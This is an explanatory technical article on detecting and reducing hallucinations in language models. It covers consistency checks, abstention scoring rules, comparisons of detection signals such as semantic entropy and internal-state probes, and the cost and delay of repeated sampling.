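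The error rates can be calculated from the published scores. With no penalty, a model's score is its share of right answers. With a penalty of 1, its score is that share minus its share of wrong answers, so the difference between the two scores is the share of wrong answers. For OpenAI's model, the check cut this share from 44 to 14 percent, while right answers fell from 49 to 42 percent.

If the check removes *a* percentage points of right answers and *e* points of wrong ones, it changes the score by *Le* − *a* points, where *L* is the penalty for a wrong answer. The check therefore raises the score when *L* is greater than *a*/*e*. For OpenAI's model, that threshold is 7/30, or about 0.23.

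| Model | Right, one answer | Right, with check | Right answers lost | Wrong answers avoided | Break-even penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 10 points | 19 points | 0.53 |
| OpenAI's model | 49% | 42% | 7 points | 30 points | 0.23 |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 13 points | 32 points | 0.41 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 3 points | 10 points | 0.30 |

On a test that counts only right answers, the check lowers every model's score by 3 to 13 points. If a wrong answer loses as many points as a right answer gains, the check improves all four models' scores. The break-even penalties correspond to correctness thresholds ranging from 19 percent for OpenAI's model to 35 percent for Gemini. A user of OpenAI's model would therefore be better off with the check unless they were willing to accept answers with less than about a one-in-five chance of being right.

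With only two samples, the check distinguished right answers from wrong ones fairly well. About 86 percent of the OpenAI model's right answers passed it, compared with 32 percent of its wrong ones. Of the answers that passed, 75 percent were right, up from 53 percent without the check.

In most of the remaining errors, the model gave matching wrong answers twice, as happens when an error repeats in every sample. These errors limit how much the check can help. With the check, the OpenAI model scores about 0 at a penalty of 3, no better than refusing every question, and about −0.84 at a penalty of 9. A medical service that wanted at least 90 percent of its answers to be right would need a stricter detector or a source to check against.

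SimpleQA suits this experiment because its answers are short and easy to compare. However, Inspect Evals' *SimpleQA/SimpleQA Verified* mentions wrong reference answers, an uneven choice of topics and redundant questions, which a cleaned-up set of 1,000 questions is meant to address. A wrong reference answer can make a right answer look like a repeated error, so the detector may be slightly better than the figures suggest. But probably only about 3 percent of the reference answers are wrong, too few to explain a 30-point fall in the error rate.

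### Telling the model how errors count

The *Nature* experiment also tested open rubrics. The prompt told the model that it should abstain if its chance of being right was below the threshold *t*, and that abstaining would earn *t* points. A right answer earned 1 point and a wrong one 0. This is the penalty rule on a different scale, because subtracting *t* from each score and dividing by 1 − *t* gives 0 for abstaining, 1 for a right answer and −*t*/(1 − *t*) for a wrong one.

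In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) told four models the scoring rule, and all of them abstained more as the threshold rose. But they still did not abstain enough at thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9, where each scored lower than it would have by refusing every question.

A model can also abstain more without following the threshold. Moon tested this with 12 versions of four openly available models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Under the *Nature* wording at a threshold of 0.75, the models abstained on 20 percent of questions on average. When Moon added a line telling them to reply only with an answer or "I abstain", they abstained on 91 percent. But with that line, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 changed the abstention rate by less than one percentage point. Without it, raising the threshold made the models abstain slightly less.

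The exact wording mattered more than the threshold. At a threshold of 0.75, two paraphrases of the same rule led to abstention rates of 35 and 10 percent, and stating the rule as a points penalty led to 24 percent. Permitting the models to abstain, with no threshold, led to 55 percent. A developer who saw abstention rise after adding an open rubric could easily think the models were responding to the stakes when they were responding to the wording.

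The models might have failed because they could not judge their chances of being right. To test this, Moon showed them one of their own answers, told them the probability that it was correct, and asked whether to give it or abstain. They still barely responded to the threshold. Some models also considered their own view of the answer, so the test does not fully isolate the cause. The models followed the rule somewhat better when given the same choice without a question or answer.

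Moon then tried to teach the rule by training a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model on thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9. The model answered 31 percent of questions at 0.5 but only 17 percent at the more lenient threshold of 0.3. At 0.75 it answered 1 percent, but asking it to reply in a few words raised this to more than 90 percent. After training on four thresholds instead of two, the model answered fewer questions as the threshold rose, as it should, but asking for a short reply again made it answer 93 percent.

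These models are much weaker than the four in *Nature*, which did respond to the threshold, so the results don't show that open rubrics must fail on the best models. But other research also finds partial compliance. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* reports that GPT-4o's abstentions depended mainly on its confidence, which mattered about ten times as much as alternatives such as question difficulty. Yet Moon notes that when Kumaran and colleagues told GPT-4o to use a threshold of only 10 percent, it abstained on 47 percent of the questions. A model can therefore have a usable measure of its confidence and still apply the wrong cut-off.

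The size of the stated penalty may also be the wrong thing to adjust. *I-CALM* (2026) tested prompts that state the payoffs for answering and abstaining. According to Moon, the models responded much more to the reward for abstaining than to the penalty for errors.

An operator can avoid the problem by applying the threshold outside the model. Moon did this with *P*(True), the model's own estimate of the probability that its answer is true, after adjusting it to match accuracy on graded questions. The system then answered 46 percent of questions at a threshold of 0.5, 17 percent at 0.75 and 4 percent at 0.9. At 0.5 it clearly outscored the prompt that offered "I abstain". But the adjustment did not always carry over to new questions. When Moon made it with general trivia and applied it to a set that included many obscure subjects, the system scored worse at 0.75 than if it had refused every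 question. An external threshold lets the operator control how often the system answers, but choosing it well requires graded examples from the intended use.

### From test scores to company decisions

The two-answer experiment shows that a company has a reason not to add a consistency check, but not that any company has rejected one because of test scores. Showing that would take evidence about how companies decide, such as internal documents or accounts from the people involved.

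A developer can also avoid losing points by reporting test results for the model alone and adding a sampling-based detector only in the product. Trained abstention is harder to separate from the model, although an instruction never to abstain may suppress some of it during a test. Scoring rules therefore explain the reluctance to train abstention better than they explain the limited use of detectors.

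OpenAI has also accepted a lower accuracy score at least once, when it released gpt-5-thinking-mini, which scored below o4-mini on SimpleQA. It then used the comparison to argue for better scoring. The drop in accuracy was smaller than that of any of the four models in the *Nature* experiment, but the decision shows that accuracy scores do not always determine what a company releases.

The argument also depends on how tests influence training. A test can serve as a public scoreboard, or a developer can use it to reward a model during reinforcement learning, which changes the model directly. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* distinguishes these two uses and points out that changing a scoreboard affects training only where the same test is also used as training data. A company could keep right-or-wrong rewards on private training problems after every public leaderboard had changed, or add penalties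 to its training while the leaderboards stayed the same.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain*, challenge the idea that training for accuracy is itself the problem. They trained three open models to answer factual questions with a reward that treated abstentions and errors alike, then used a separate confidence check to choose which answers to withhold. They compared this method with three ways of training models to abstain, with every method answering the same share of questions. Its average error rate among the answers given was 1.5 to 9.4 percentage points lower than those of the other three.

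Zhang and colleagues examined whether the benefit of abstention training came from giving more right answers or from choosing better which answers to withhold. They compared TruthRL, which rewards abstentions more than errors, with semantic entropy applied to the same starting model. The starting model had got about 84 percent of the questions on which TruthRL abstained wrong, and semantic entropy did just as well by this measure. TruthRL's remaining advantage came from answering more questions correctly.

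This suggests that a developer could keep training for accuracy and leave abstention to a detector. However, the accuracy training often weakened the model's own signals of confidence. The best results came from a small classifier applied to the model's internal state, which the team had to refit with graded answers after training. This requires access to that internal state, so a company can do it with its own model but an outside user of a closed model can't.

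Zhang and colleagues also criticize using any single score to compare models that abstain at different rates. In their example, one model answers 5 percent of questions and gets 99 percent of those right, while another answers 80 percent and gets 90 percent right. With a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer, the second model scores higher, by 0.64 to 0.05. With a penalty of 9, the first scores higher, by 0.045 to 0. Yet the second model might also get 99 percent right if it answered only the 5 percent of questions on which it was most confident. Its low score may reflect a poorly chosen cut-off rather than an inability to recognize its errors.

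An open rubric partly addresses this objection because it states the cut-off the model should use, but Moon's results show that weaker models often can't follow the instruction. A fairer comparison would report error rates when different shares of the questions are answered. This is easy to do for a detector with an adjustable cut-off and harder for a model with a fixed tendency to abstain.

### Whether users prefer confident answers

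A model could learn to guess even if no leaderboard existed. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that if the human ratings used in reinforcement learning favour length and confidence over accuracy, the model learns to produce detailed fabrications. A company that wants to keep its users may also have an incentive to let its chatbot guess rather than decline to answer.

Some evidence suggests that expressing doubt makes a chatbot less persuasive. *Why Bother Me Again?* (2026) cites a 2024 experiment by Kim, Liao and colleagues, in which people used search answers from a language model. When the model hedged in the first person, people's own answers became more accurate, but they had less confidence in the model's answers and were less willing to act on them. Hedges are meant to lower confidence somewhat, since people should rely less on doubtful answers. But a company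 that measured satisfaction instead of users' accuracy might still see the change as a failure.

People also say they want to know how confident a chatbot is. In *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), an interview study, every participant thought this was important. Most preferred a percentage to a label such as "high confidence", and one particularly wanted a percentage for a question about a drug. But they disagreed about what confidence meant, and one assumed that a very confident system had already verified its answer. A stated confidence could therefore mislead people even if it were well calibrated. What people ask for in an interview may also differ from what they choose when one chatbot answers and another declines.

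Unlike hedging, abstaining leaves the user without an answer. With the two-answer check, OpenAI's model declined 44 percent of the SimpleQA questions, up from 7 percent. Most everyday questions are easier, so it would decline a smaller share of them. But users notice a refusal immediately and may never discover that a confident answer was wrong. This could make guessing attractive to a company even if errors harm its users more than refusals do.

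In *Nature*, Kalai, Nachum, Vempala and Zhang concede that users rarely state a correctness threshold. A test can include a stated three-point penalty for each error, but someone asking a chatbot about a medicine usually doesn't say how sure they need it to be. The company has to choose a default threshold for them, and open rubrics don't provide a way to decide what it should be.

User preferences can also shape the tests. WildBench gives "I don't know" a low rating because it doesn't help the user, so its scoring favours guessing. If such preferences are the main cause of guessing, new benchmark scoring alone won't change how chatbots behave. Models could learn to abstain on tests whose instructions include a penalty for wrong answers and still guess in ordinary conversation, where no one mentions a penalty.

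## Which signal best separates right answers from wrong ones

A developer who trains a model for accuracy and leaves abstention to a separate detector has to decide what the detector should measure. It could measure disagreement among samples, the confidence the model writes out, the model's judgement of whether its answer is true, the probabilities of the tokens in that answer, or the model's internal state. Scores from separate papers are hard to compare because the models, questions and grading differ, so several recent studies ran many detectors on the same answers.

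### Many detectors on the same answers

In OpenHalDet, the broadest of these comparisons, Li and colleagues tested detectors on answers from two Llama and two Qwen3 models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. They drew five samples per question at temperature 1 and gave the same five to every detector that needed them. GPT-4o-mini labelled the answers as right or wrong. The table shows the AUROC of six detectors, averaged over eight sets of questions. Some sets are multiple-choice, and some come with a text that contains the answer.

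| Signal | Llama 3B | Llama 8B | Qwen3 8B | Qwen3 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence the model writes out | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.64 |
| Model's true-or-false judgement of its answer | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| Token probabilities of one answer | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Five samples, SelfCheckGPT's entailment variant | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Five samples, semantic entropy | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.59 | 0.59 |
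| Classifier trained on the internal state | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.74 |

With all four models, the token probabilities of a single answer separated right answers from wrong ones at least as well as any comparison of five answers. With the Llama models, SelfCheckGPT beat both ways of asking the model about its own answer. With the Qwen3 models, the true-or-false judgement beat every sampling-based detector by at least 0.11. The written confidence also beat all of those detectors on the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3.

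Unlike the other detectors, the classifier had trained on graded answers to questions from the same dataset.

Semantic entropy scored far below the 0.79 it averaged in the 2024 experiments, but here it had five samples instead of ten, and different kinds of questions. How the samples were compared also mattered. On maths problems with the 8-billion-parameter Llama, semantic entropy scored 0.51 and SelfCheckGPT's entailment variant scored 0.81 from the same five samples. Grouping long worked solutions by meaning lost a useful signal that the samples contained.

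The order changes again outside question answering:

- On reading questions in many languages, semantic entropy scored 0.76 with the smaller Llama, the classifier 0.68 and the true-or-false judgement 0.52.
- When the larger Llama had to call software tools, the classifier reached 0.93, the best sampling-based detector 0.79 and written confidence 0.54.
- On maths with the larger Qwen3, simply measuring how many words the samples shared scored 0.82, ahead of the classifier's 0.77.
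- On summaries, no detector scored above 0.70 with any model.

An older comparison favours sampling more clearly. Bouchard and Chauhan (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Language Models*, took 1,000 questions from each of six datasets and drew 15 samples per question from GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro, besides the answer being checked. Detectors based on sampling or token probabilities generally beat a model acting as judge. On simple maths word problems answered by Gemini, a version of semantic entropy reached an AUROC of 0.88, while the better of two judges reached 0.51, about the same as guessing. On open questions from real Google searches, 28 percent of Gemini's answers were right, compared with 63 percent of those that passed a cut-off of 0.6 on the best sampling-based score.

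The judges could reply only "Correct", "Incorrect" or "I am not sure", which gave three possible scores. OpenHalDet used a much finer measure, the probability that the model assigned to the word "False". This difference, along with newer models, may explain why self-judgement did so much better in OpenHalDet. Bouchard and Chauhan also found that the better detectors did not rank in a fixed order. For example, the lowest token probability in an answer was an excellent signal on the Google questions but a poor one on the GSM8K maths problems.

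Which signal scores higher can even depend on how a researcher averages the results. *HalluScan* (Cherif, 2026) tested four models of 1.5 to 3 billion parameters on 150 questions, with five samples each. Over all 600 answers, self-evaluation had an AUROC of 0.688 and agreement between samples had 0.638. When the scores were averaged over each combination of model and dataset, agreement was higher, at 0.686 to 0.627, but this difference was not statistically significant.

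The first of those averages is hard to interpret because the models got 93 percent of the answers wrong on one dataset and 2.5 percent on another. A score that only reflected which dataset a question came from would look like a good detector. The paper also describes self-evaluation both as a rating of a single answer and as a method that needs five samples, so it is unclear what the winning score measured. HalluScan is therefore weak evidence for either signal.

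Sampling also came second in a test across languages. *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?* (Datta, Chilukuri and colleagues, 2026) compared a classifier trained on the model's internal state with semantic entropy and the word-counting variant of SelfCheckGPT. The test covered four models with 7 to 70 billion parameters and questions in English, German, Hindi, Bengali and Urdu. The classifier did best, and its performance often fell much less than the models' accuracy when the questions were not in English. But it performed poorly when it was trained on English answers and tested on another language. The word-counting variant was also one of the weaker forms of SelfCheckGPT in the original tests, so the comparison did not include the strongest form of sampling.

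A developer with access to a model's internals can often find a better signal than disagreement between samples. For a user who sees only the text, comparing samples usually works better than asking the model for its confidence as a percentage, but the Qwen3 results show that this depends on the model. Testing the signals on a few hundred graded questions from the intended use would be a better guide than a published ranking.

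### Errors that repeat in every sample

When a model repeats the same error in every sample, a measure of disagreement gives that error the lowest possible risk score. Any threshold that flags the error would also flag every other unanimous answer, including the right ones.

Whether an error counts as repeated depends partly on the number of samples. If the model gives a particular wrong answer with probability *q*, all *n* samples will contain it with probability *qⁿ*. When *q* is 0.9, the error appears in all of the samples 59 percent of the time with five samples and 35 percent with ten, so more samples help a great deal. When *q* is 0.99, it appears in all of them 90 percent of the time with ten samples and still 37 percent with a hundred.

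Measurements of how common such errors are differ accordingly. Li and colleagues in Nanjing (not the OpenHalDet team) got their figure of 12 percent of errors from ten samples per question on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia articles. That figure probably understates the problem because it counts only identical outputs, and semantic entropy would also miss errors that the model repeats in different words. In the *Nature* experiment by Kalai and colleagues, about 32 percent of the OpenAI model's wrong answers on SimpleQA passed a comparison of two samples, but some of those would have failed a comparison of ten.

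The share of repeated errors limits how well any sampling-based detector can do. Call that share *r*, and let *u* be the share of right answers that are also unanimous. At best, the detector ranks every varied error above every right answer. A repeated error ties with a unanimous right answer, which counts as half in the AUROC, and ranks below all other right answers. The highest possible AUROC is therefore

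(1 − *r*) + *ru*/2

The table assumes that 60 percent of right answers are unanimous.

| Errors that repeat in every sample | Most errors the detector can flag | Highest possible AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 12% | 88% | 0.92 |
| 30% | 70% | 0.79 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.65 |

Real detectors fall short of these limits. In the Nanjing group's tests on SQuAD, a cut-off that accepted 80 percent of right answers also accepted 30.3 percent of wrong ones.

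The limit can also tighten as models improve. Suppose a model gets 300 of 1,000 questions wrong and repeats 36 of those errors, or 12 percent, in every sample. A better model gets only 120 wrong but still repeats 36, or 30 percent. Even a perfect measure of disagreement would miss the 36 repeated errors in both cases, so users of the filtered system would see no fewer errors from the better model. These numbers are invented, but they follow the pattern Tan and colleagues found in Qwen and Llama models, where varied errors fell sharply with size and repeated ones did not.

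On HalluScan's small models, semantic entropy tended to be higher for right answers than for wrong ones, so Cherif reversed the scores before reporting them. The paper's results give little support to its explanation that small models converge on common misconceptions when they are wrong. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to bring out misconceptions, the unreversed score was slightly better than chance, at about 0.55. The reversed pattern was strongest on school science questions, where only 5 of 200 answers were wrong, too few to support any explanation.

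### Rewording, other models and combined signals

One way to detect errors that a model repeats is to change the question between samples. A model may give the same wrong answer every time to one wording but a different answer to another. When Kim and colleagues varied the phrasing, the instructions and the sampling settings, two small models corrected or hedged 64 percent of their errors under at least one variant.

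Rewording a question can also create disagreement when the original answer was right. When Datta and colleagues asked a 70-billion-parameter Llama model for the capital of Irion County, it correctly answered Mertzon in English and German, but answered Albemarle in Hindi and Harbor Beach in Bengali. Translation is an extreme form of rewording, and a detector that compared answers across the four languages would have flagged the correct English answer because the model is weaker in Hindi and Bengali. Operators who use rewording therefore need to check that the new versions are no harder than the original.

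Another reply is to compare different models, which may not share the same errors. Manchingal and colleagues partly tested this idea by comparing several fine-tuned variants of one model. On multiple-choice questions, their three systems settled on a single answer for 73 to 91 percent of questions, and 89 to 98 percent of those answers were right. When the researchers corrupted the supplied text, the share of questions on which the systems settled fell from 87–92 percent to 65–71 percent.

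But the variants all shared the same underlying model and differed only in small add-ons. Comparing them can expose an answer that fine-tuning happened to favour, but a misconception from the original training text would probably appear in all of them. Models from different companies differ more, but they also learn from much of the same public text, so two chatbots exposed to the same false claim may well agree on it. Full Fact (2026) reported in August that several chatbots gave misinformation when its staff asked about false claims circulating online, both before and after it had published articles about those claims.

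A second model can also judge the first model's answer instead of producing its own. When Bouchard and Chauhan tested this, it worked little better than self-judgement. On the Google questions, the outside judge had an F1 score of 0.48, compared with 0.57 for the best sampling-based detector. Judges have improved since then, and a stronger one could detect an error that the first model always makes, if the judge has learned the right answer.

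Combining signals is the easiest of these replies to implement. Bouchard and Chauhan computed a weighted average of their confidence scores, with weights tuned on graded answers. The combination ranked first or second by AUROC on four of the six datasets, but the gains were modest. On GSM8K, its F1 score was 0.62, compared with 0.58 for the best single detector. On questions about obscure facts, it did worse than the best single detector, scoring 0.49 compared with 0.53. An average can flag a repeated error only if at least one of its signals gives that error a low score. A trained classifier or a check against a source might do so, but another measure of agreement would not.

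Trained confidence could be the best signal for separating right answers from wrong ones, because a calibration reward like the one Damani and colleagues use penalizes a confident wrong answer even if the model gives it every time. The model therefore learns to lower its confidence on training questions it consistently gets wrong, but this may not carry over to misconceptions that the training did not cover.

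The evidence is indirect. In HalluScan, self-evaluation scored 0.71 on TruthfulQA and agreement between samples scored 0.68. Only about 14 of the 200 answers were right, so the difference means little. The models were also small and had no special training in stating confidence. A proper test would take a model with that training, separate the errors that vary across samples from those that repeat, and compare the model's stated confidence on each kind.

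### Restoring variety after training

Companies train their models extensively after pretraining, which could make the models repeat the same error across samples more often. Anthropic's 2022 experiments suggested that reinforcement learning narrows the range of a model's responses. In OpenHalDet, sampling-based detectors were also weaker on Qwen3 than on the older Llama models. Neither result is a direct measure of how much the variety of answers shrank.

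The Nanjing group also writes that the answers of models trained to follow instructions may vary too little, but it bases this on earlier literature and did not compare models before and after such training. It tries to restore the variety with two fine-tuning methods. One pairs each training question with several wordings of the right answer. The other has the model write sets of answers to a question and trains it to prefer sets with varied wording to sets of near-copies. In both methods, all the training answers to a question mean the same thing. The group hopes that a model with more varied wording will still give one meaning when it knows the answer but several when it does not.

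Li and colleagues tested this on Llama, Mistral and Qwen models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The table averages their results over the three models. The AUROC column covers three sets of questions, and the accuracy column covers trivia, where accuracy changed most.

| Fine-tuning | AUROC of semantic entropy | Accuracy on trivia |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.71 | 65% |
| Ordinary, one wording per answer | 0.74 | 55% |
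| Several wordings per answer | 0.75 | 58% |
| Preference for varied sets | 0.75 | 66% |
| Both methods for variety | 0.76 | 58% |

Using both methods raised the AUROC by about 0.05, and ordinary fine-tuning achieved half of that gain without trying to increase variety. Further training therefore does not always weaken the signal. Training the model to prefer varied sets looks like the best option, because it improved detection without reducing accuracy. The other forms of fine-tuning lowered accuracy on trivia by 6 to 10 points, which is a large loss for a slightly better detector.

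Training on several wordings did make repeated errors easier to catch. With a cut-off that accepted 80 percent of right answers, the share of missed errors fell from 33.7 to 19.0 percent on Google queries and from 30.3 to 22.4 percent on SQuAD. The group also reports that disagreement among a fine-tuned model's answers helps predict the original model's errors. A company could leave its product unchanged and use the fine-tuned copy only as a detector, which would avoid the loss of accuracy.

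### Variation in current chatbots

Nearly all of these comparisons use small open models, but in the *Nature* experiment, disagreement between two answers still helped separate right answers from wrong ones in four leading models of late 2025.

A Google DeepMind test from November 2026 shows variation in newer models. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models 544 prompts that most people would find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs without steam in a picture. The prompts come in families of four closely related tasks. The five best models got 96 to 98 percent of single attempts right and succeeded at least once in four attempts on every family. When all four attempts at a family had to succeed, these models' average fell to 85.8 percent. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did best with 92.4 percent, according to Rojas (2026), in *An AI reliability test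 scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*. One of the weaker models scored 18.6 percent.

These figures suggest that the best models' failures are scattered. A model that is right on 97 percent of attempts and fails at random would get all four attempts right about 89 percent of the time, which is close to the reported average. It would do so 97 percent of the time if it always failed on the same 3 percent of families. However, the attempts cover related tasks as well as repeats of the same one, so a model could still give the same wrong answer to a particular prompt every time.

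The exam also provides little evidence about factual recall, because visual tasks account for 73 percent of the wrong answers. Kelly and colleagues built the families from prompts that at least one of five models had failed at least once in four attempts, so the failure rates are not typical of everyday use.

Full Fact's daily questions to chatbots come closer to ordinary use. The charity checked whether each chatbot gave materially the same answer over time and when asked in different ways. It found clear inconsistencies in "a handful of cases", including one in which a model abandoned a coherent answer altogether. Over ten weeks, an answer can also change because a company updates its model or a search returns different pages, so not all the changes can be treated as the random variation that a sampling-based detector measures. A check on a single day might have missed some of these changes.

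Training a model to abstain could weaken the signal in another way. Suppose a model makes 70 varied errors and 30 repeated ones, and training teaches it to abstain on half of the varied errors but none of the repeated ones. It now makes 65 errors, 35 of them varied. A sampling-based detector can flag only the varied errors, so the maximum share it can catch falls from 70 to 54 percent, even though the model has become more reliable. If the training also taught the model to abstain on repeated errors, that maximum would fall less or might even rise.

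OpenHalDet cannot show which of these happens, because it leaves abstentions out of the scores and its models had not been trained specifically to abstain. The *Nature* experiment gives some evidence that the two approaches can work together. The OpenAI model already declined 7 percent of the questions when no check was applied, and comparing two answers still cut its wrong answers from 44 to 14 percent. A model such as gpt-5-thinking-mini, which declined 52 percent of SimpleQA questions and got 26 percent wrong, would be a harder test of whether comparing samples still helps once a model has learned to abstain often.

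## What repeated sampling costs and how far the cost can fall

Each extra sample costs about as much to generate as the answer itself. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (Kossen, Han and colleagues, 2024) estimates that semantic entropy makes a question 5 to 10 times as expensive to answer, and calls this a major hurdle to practical use. Checking an answer can cost anywhere from a few cents for a short factual one to several dollars for one that follows long reasoning.

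### The price of one checked answer

The 2024 version of semantic entropy needs ten answers besides the one the user sees. Those ten form 10 × 9 / 2 = 45 pairs, and each pair may need an entailment judgement in both directions, so comparing them can take up to 90 judgements. It usually takes fewer, because the software compares each answer only with the first member of each existing group. If all ten answers agree, they form one group, and the software compares only 9 pairs (18 judgements).

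AI companies charge separately for input and output tokens, and the reasoning a model writes before its answer counts as output. OpenAI's *Flagship models* lists GPT-6.2 Astra at a standard price of $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. Cached input, which OpenAI has recently processed and stored, costs $0.40 per million tokens. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists the same input and output prices for Fable, with cached input at $0.20. Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic recommends for most everyday work, costs half as much per token as Fable, according to Anthropic's *Pricing*.

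The table applies the GPT-6.2 Astra prices to three invented requests, each ending in a 20-token answer. It assumes that the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol, at $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, makes the entailment judgements, and that each judgement takes 150 input tokens and 5 output tokens. Amounts are in US cents.

| Request | Input tokens | Output tokens | One answer | Ten more samples | Comparing them |
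|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short question | 50 | 20 | 0.12 | 1.2 | 0.6–3.2 |
| Question about a long document, cached | 20,000 | 20 | 16 | 13 | 0.6–3.2 |
| Question that needs long reasoning | 50 | 10,000 | 40 | 400 | 0.6–3.2 |

For the short question, comparing the answers can cost more than generating them. Checking makes the answer cost 16 to 37 times as much, though still less than 5 cents. An operator can avoid most of the comparison cost by running a small entailment model on its own hardware. Alternatively, having GPT-6.2 Sol sort all ten answers in a single request would cost about a tenth of a cent.

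Caching makes the biggest difference for the long document. Without it, the ten samples would cost $1.61, because the model would process the document ten more times. With it, they cost 13 cents, including 4 cents extra for storing the document, so the check roughly doubles the price of the answer. The other requests can't use the stored version until the first request has finished processing the document, which adds a short delay.

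Caching does almost nothing for the other two requests. A 50-token question may be too short to cache. Claude Opus 5, for example, caches only prompts of 512 tokens or more, according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*. In the reasoning example, nearly all the cost is for output, which the model has to generate again for every sample, so the checked answer costs about $4.40 instead of 40 cents.

Sampling from a cheaper model would reduce all these figures. Ten reasoning samples from GPT-6.2 Sol would cost $1 instead of $4, but they would measure Sol's uncertainty rather than Astra's. The two probably overlap, since a question that is hard for one model is often hard for the other. But the check would miss questions where only Astra is uncertain and falsely flag those where only Sol is.

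These are prices for outside customers. A company that runs its own model pays for computing instead, which presumably costs less, and it can process a prompt once for all the samples.

### The bill for the two-answer experiment

Kalai and colleagues' *Nature* experiment cost $2,778.56, according to *Reproducing the experiments*. The four tested models accounted for $2,620.55 of that, and grading by GPT-4.1 for the other $158.01.

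Each model's bill covers much more than adding a check to one set of answers. Each model answered 4,326 questions twice under each of five conditions: the question alone, and the question with each of four stated penalties for errors. That makes 43,260 answers per model. The last column shows the bill divided by this total, which probably overstates the price per answer slightly because the bills seem to include the consistency checks.

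| Model | Bill | Cost per answer |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | $949.52 | 2.2 cents |
| Gemini 3 Pro | $826.18 | 1.9 cents |
| GPT-5.2 | $690.45 | 1.6 cents |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | $154.40 | 0.4 cents |

Every model answered the same questions, and the answers were short, so most of the sixfold difference between Grok 4 and Opus 4.5 probably comes from how much each model reasoned before answering.

An operator who wanted only the check would pay roughly 0.4 to 2.2 cents per question for one more answer and a comparison. At the average of 1.5 cents, a service with a million such questions a day would pay about $15,000 a day. This excludes grading, since a product has no reference answers to grade against.

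### Delay

The samples are independent, so a server can generate them in parallel. Ten samples cost ten times as much as one but take little longer when generated this way. Claude Opus 5 writes 52.8 tokens per second, according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*. At that speed, 10,000 tokens of reasoning take just over three minutes. Ten more answers of that length would take about half an hour one after another, but only about three minutes in parallel.

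But the check has to wait for the slowest sample. If the time for an answer varied evenly between two and four minutes, a single answer would take three minutes on average, and the slowest of eleven about 3 minutes 50 seconds.

Most chatbots show text as the model generates it. A 300-token reply takes about six seconds at the same speed, but the user can start reading almost at once. A product that checks the reply first has to hold back the whole text until the samples and the comparison are finished. It could instead show the reply immediately and add a warning afterwards, but by then the user may have read or copied the false statement. The same choice applies to support checkers such as HaluGate, because they also need the finished answer.

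Delay therefore matters most in quick conversation, where an extra sample takes little compute. Someone who has already waited three minutes for a reasoned answer may not mind another 50 seconds, but sampling more reasoned answers takes a lot of compute.

Providers charge more for fast responses and discount some requests that can wait. Anthropic charges twice the normal price for a mode of Fable 5.2 that is up to 2.5 times as fast. OpenAI charges three times the standard rate for its fastest mode of GPT-6.2 Astra, and will charge six times the standard rate from March 2027. It also takes 40 percent off eligible background requests that can wait up to eight hours. A publisher that checks a batch of articles overnight could use this discount for its samples, but a live chatbot could not.

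### Drawing fewer samples

The simplest way to reduce computation is to draw fewer samples, such as the four that were nearly enough for SelfCheckGPT or the two in the *Nature* experiment. With few samples, though, a simple count understates how much the model's answers vary. Discrete semantic entropy is 0 for both two identical answers and ten, although ten are much stronger evidence that the model consistently gives the same answer.

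Ciosek, Felicioni and Ghiassian (2025), in *Hallucination Detection on a Budget*, developed a method at Spotify that takes this into account. It starts with a belief about how the model's probability might be divided among the possible meanings, updates the belief after each sample, and calculates the entropy to expect. Suppose there are *K* possible meanings, and *c*ⱼ of the *N* samples have meaning *j*. If every division of the probability is equally likely at the start, the expected entropy is

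*h*(*N* + *K*) − Σ [(*c*ⱼ + 1)/(*N* + *K*)] *h*(*c*ⱼ + 1)

where *h*(*n*) = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/*n* and the sum runs over all the meanings. With three possible meanings, the expected entropy is 0.83 nats before any sample. It is 0.78 after two identical answers and 0.47 after ten.

The full method also uses the probability the model gave each sampled text, so even one sample is informative. If the model gave the text "Paris" a probability of 0.9, the meaning "Paris" must have a probability of at least 0.9, which leaves at most 0.1 for all other meanings. Since nobody knows in advance how many meanings a question allows, the method estimates the number from a small separate set of questions.

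The method also tracks how uncertain its entropy estimate is and can stop sampling once the estimate is precise enough, so that easy questions get fewer samples than hard ones.

In the journal version of their paper, Ciosek and colleagues report that their method matched the AUROC of the 2024 approach with 53 percent as many samples. An earlier version gave 59 percent. At 53 percent, the cost of extra samples in the reasoning example would fall from $4 for ten samples to about $2.10. The cost of comparing answers would fall faster, because going from ten answers to five cuts the number of pairs from 45 to 10.

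Sun, Li and colleagues, in *Efficient Hallucination Detection*, later combined adaptive stopping with steering the samples towards meanings that have not yet appeared. On four question sets, their method needed about half as many samples as existing methods when the number of samples was small. With equal numbers of samples, its average AUROC was 12.6 percent higher. The saving in samples is relative to earlier methods, so it doesn't necessarily add to the one Ciosek and colleagues found.

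Adaptive stopping saves money but adds delay, because the system has to check each sample before drawing another. Five reasoning answers of three minutes each would take about 15 minutes in sequence. Drawing them in pairs would shorten the delay but might produce one more sample than needed.

### Reading uncertainty from a single answer

The largest saving in computation comes from drawing no extra samples when the product is in use. Kossen and colleagues, in the Oxford group that developed semantic entropy, trained a small classifier called a semantic entropy probe. It predicts semantic entropy from a model's hidden states, which are the lists of numbers each layer computes as the model processes a token.

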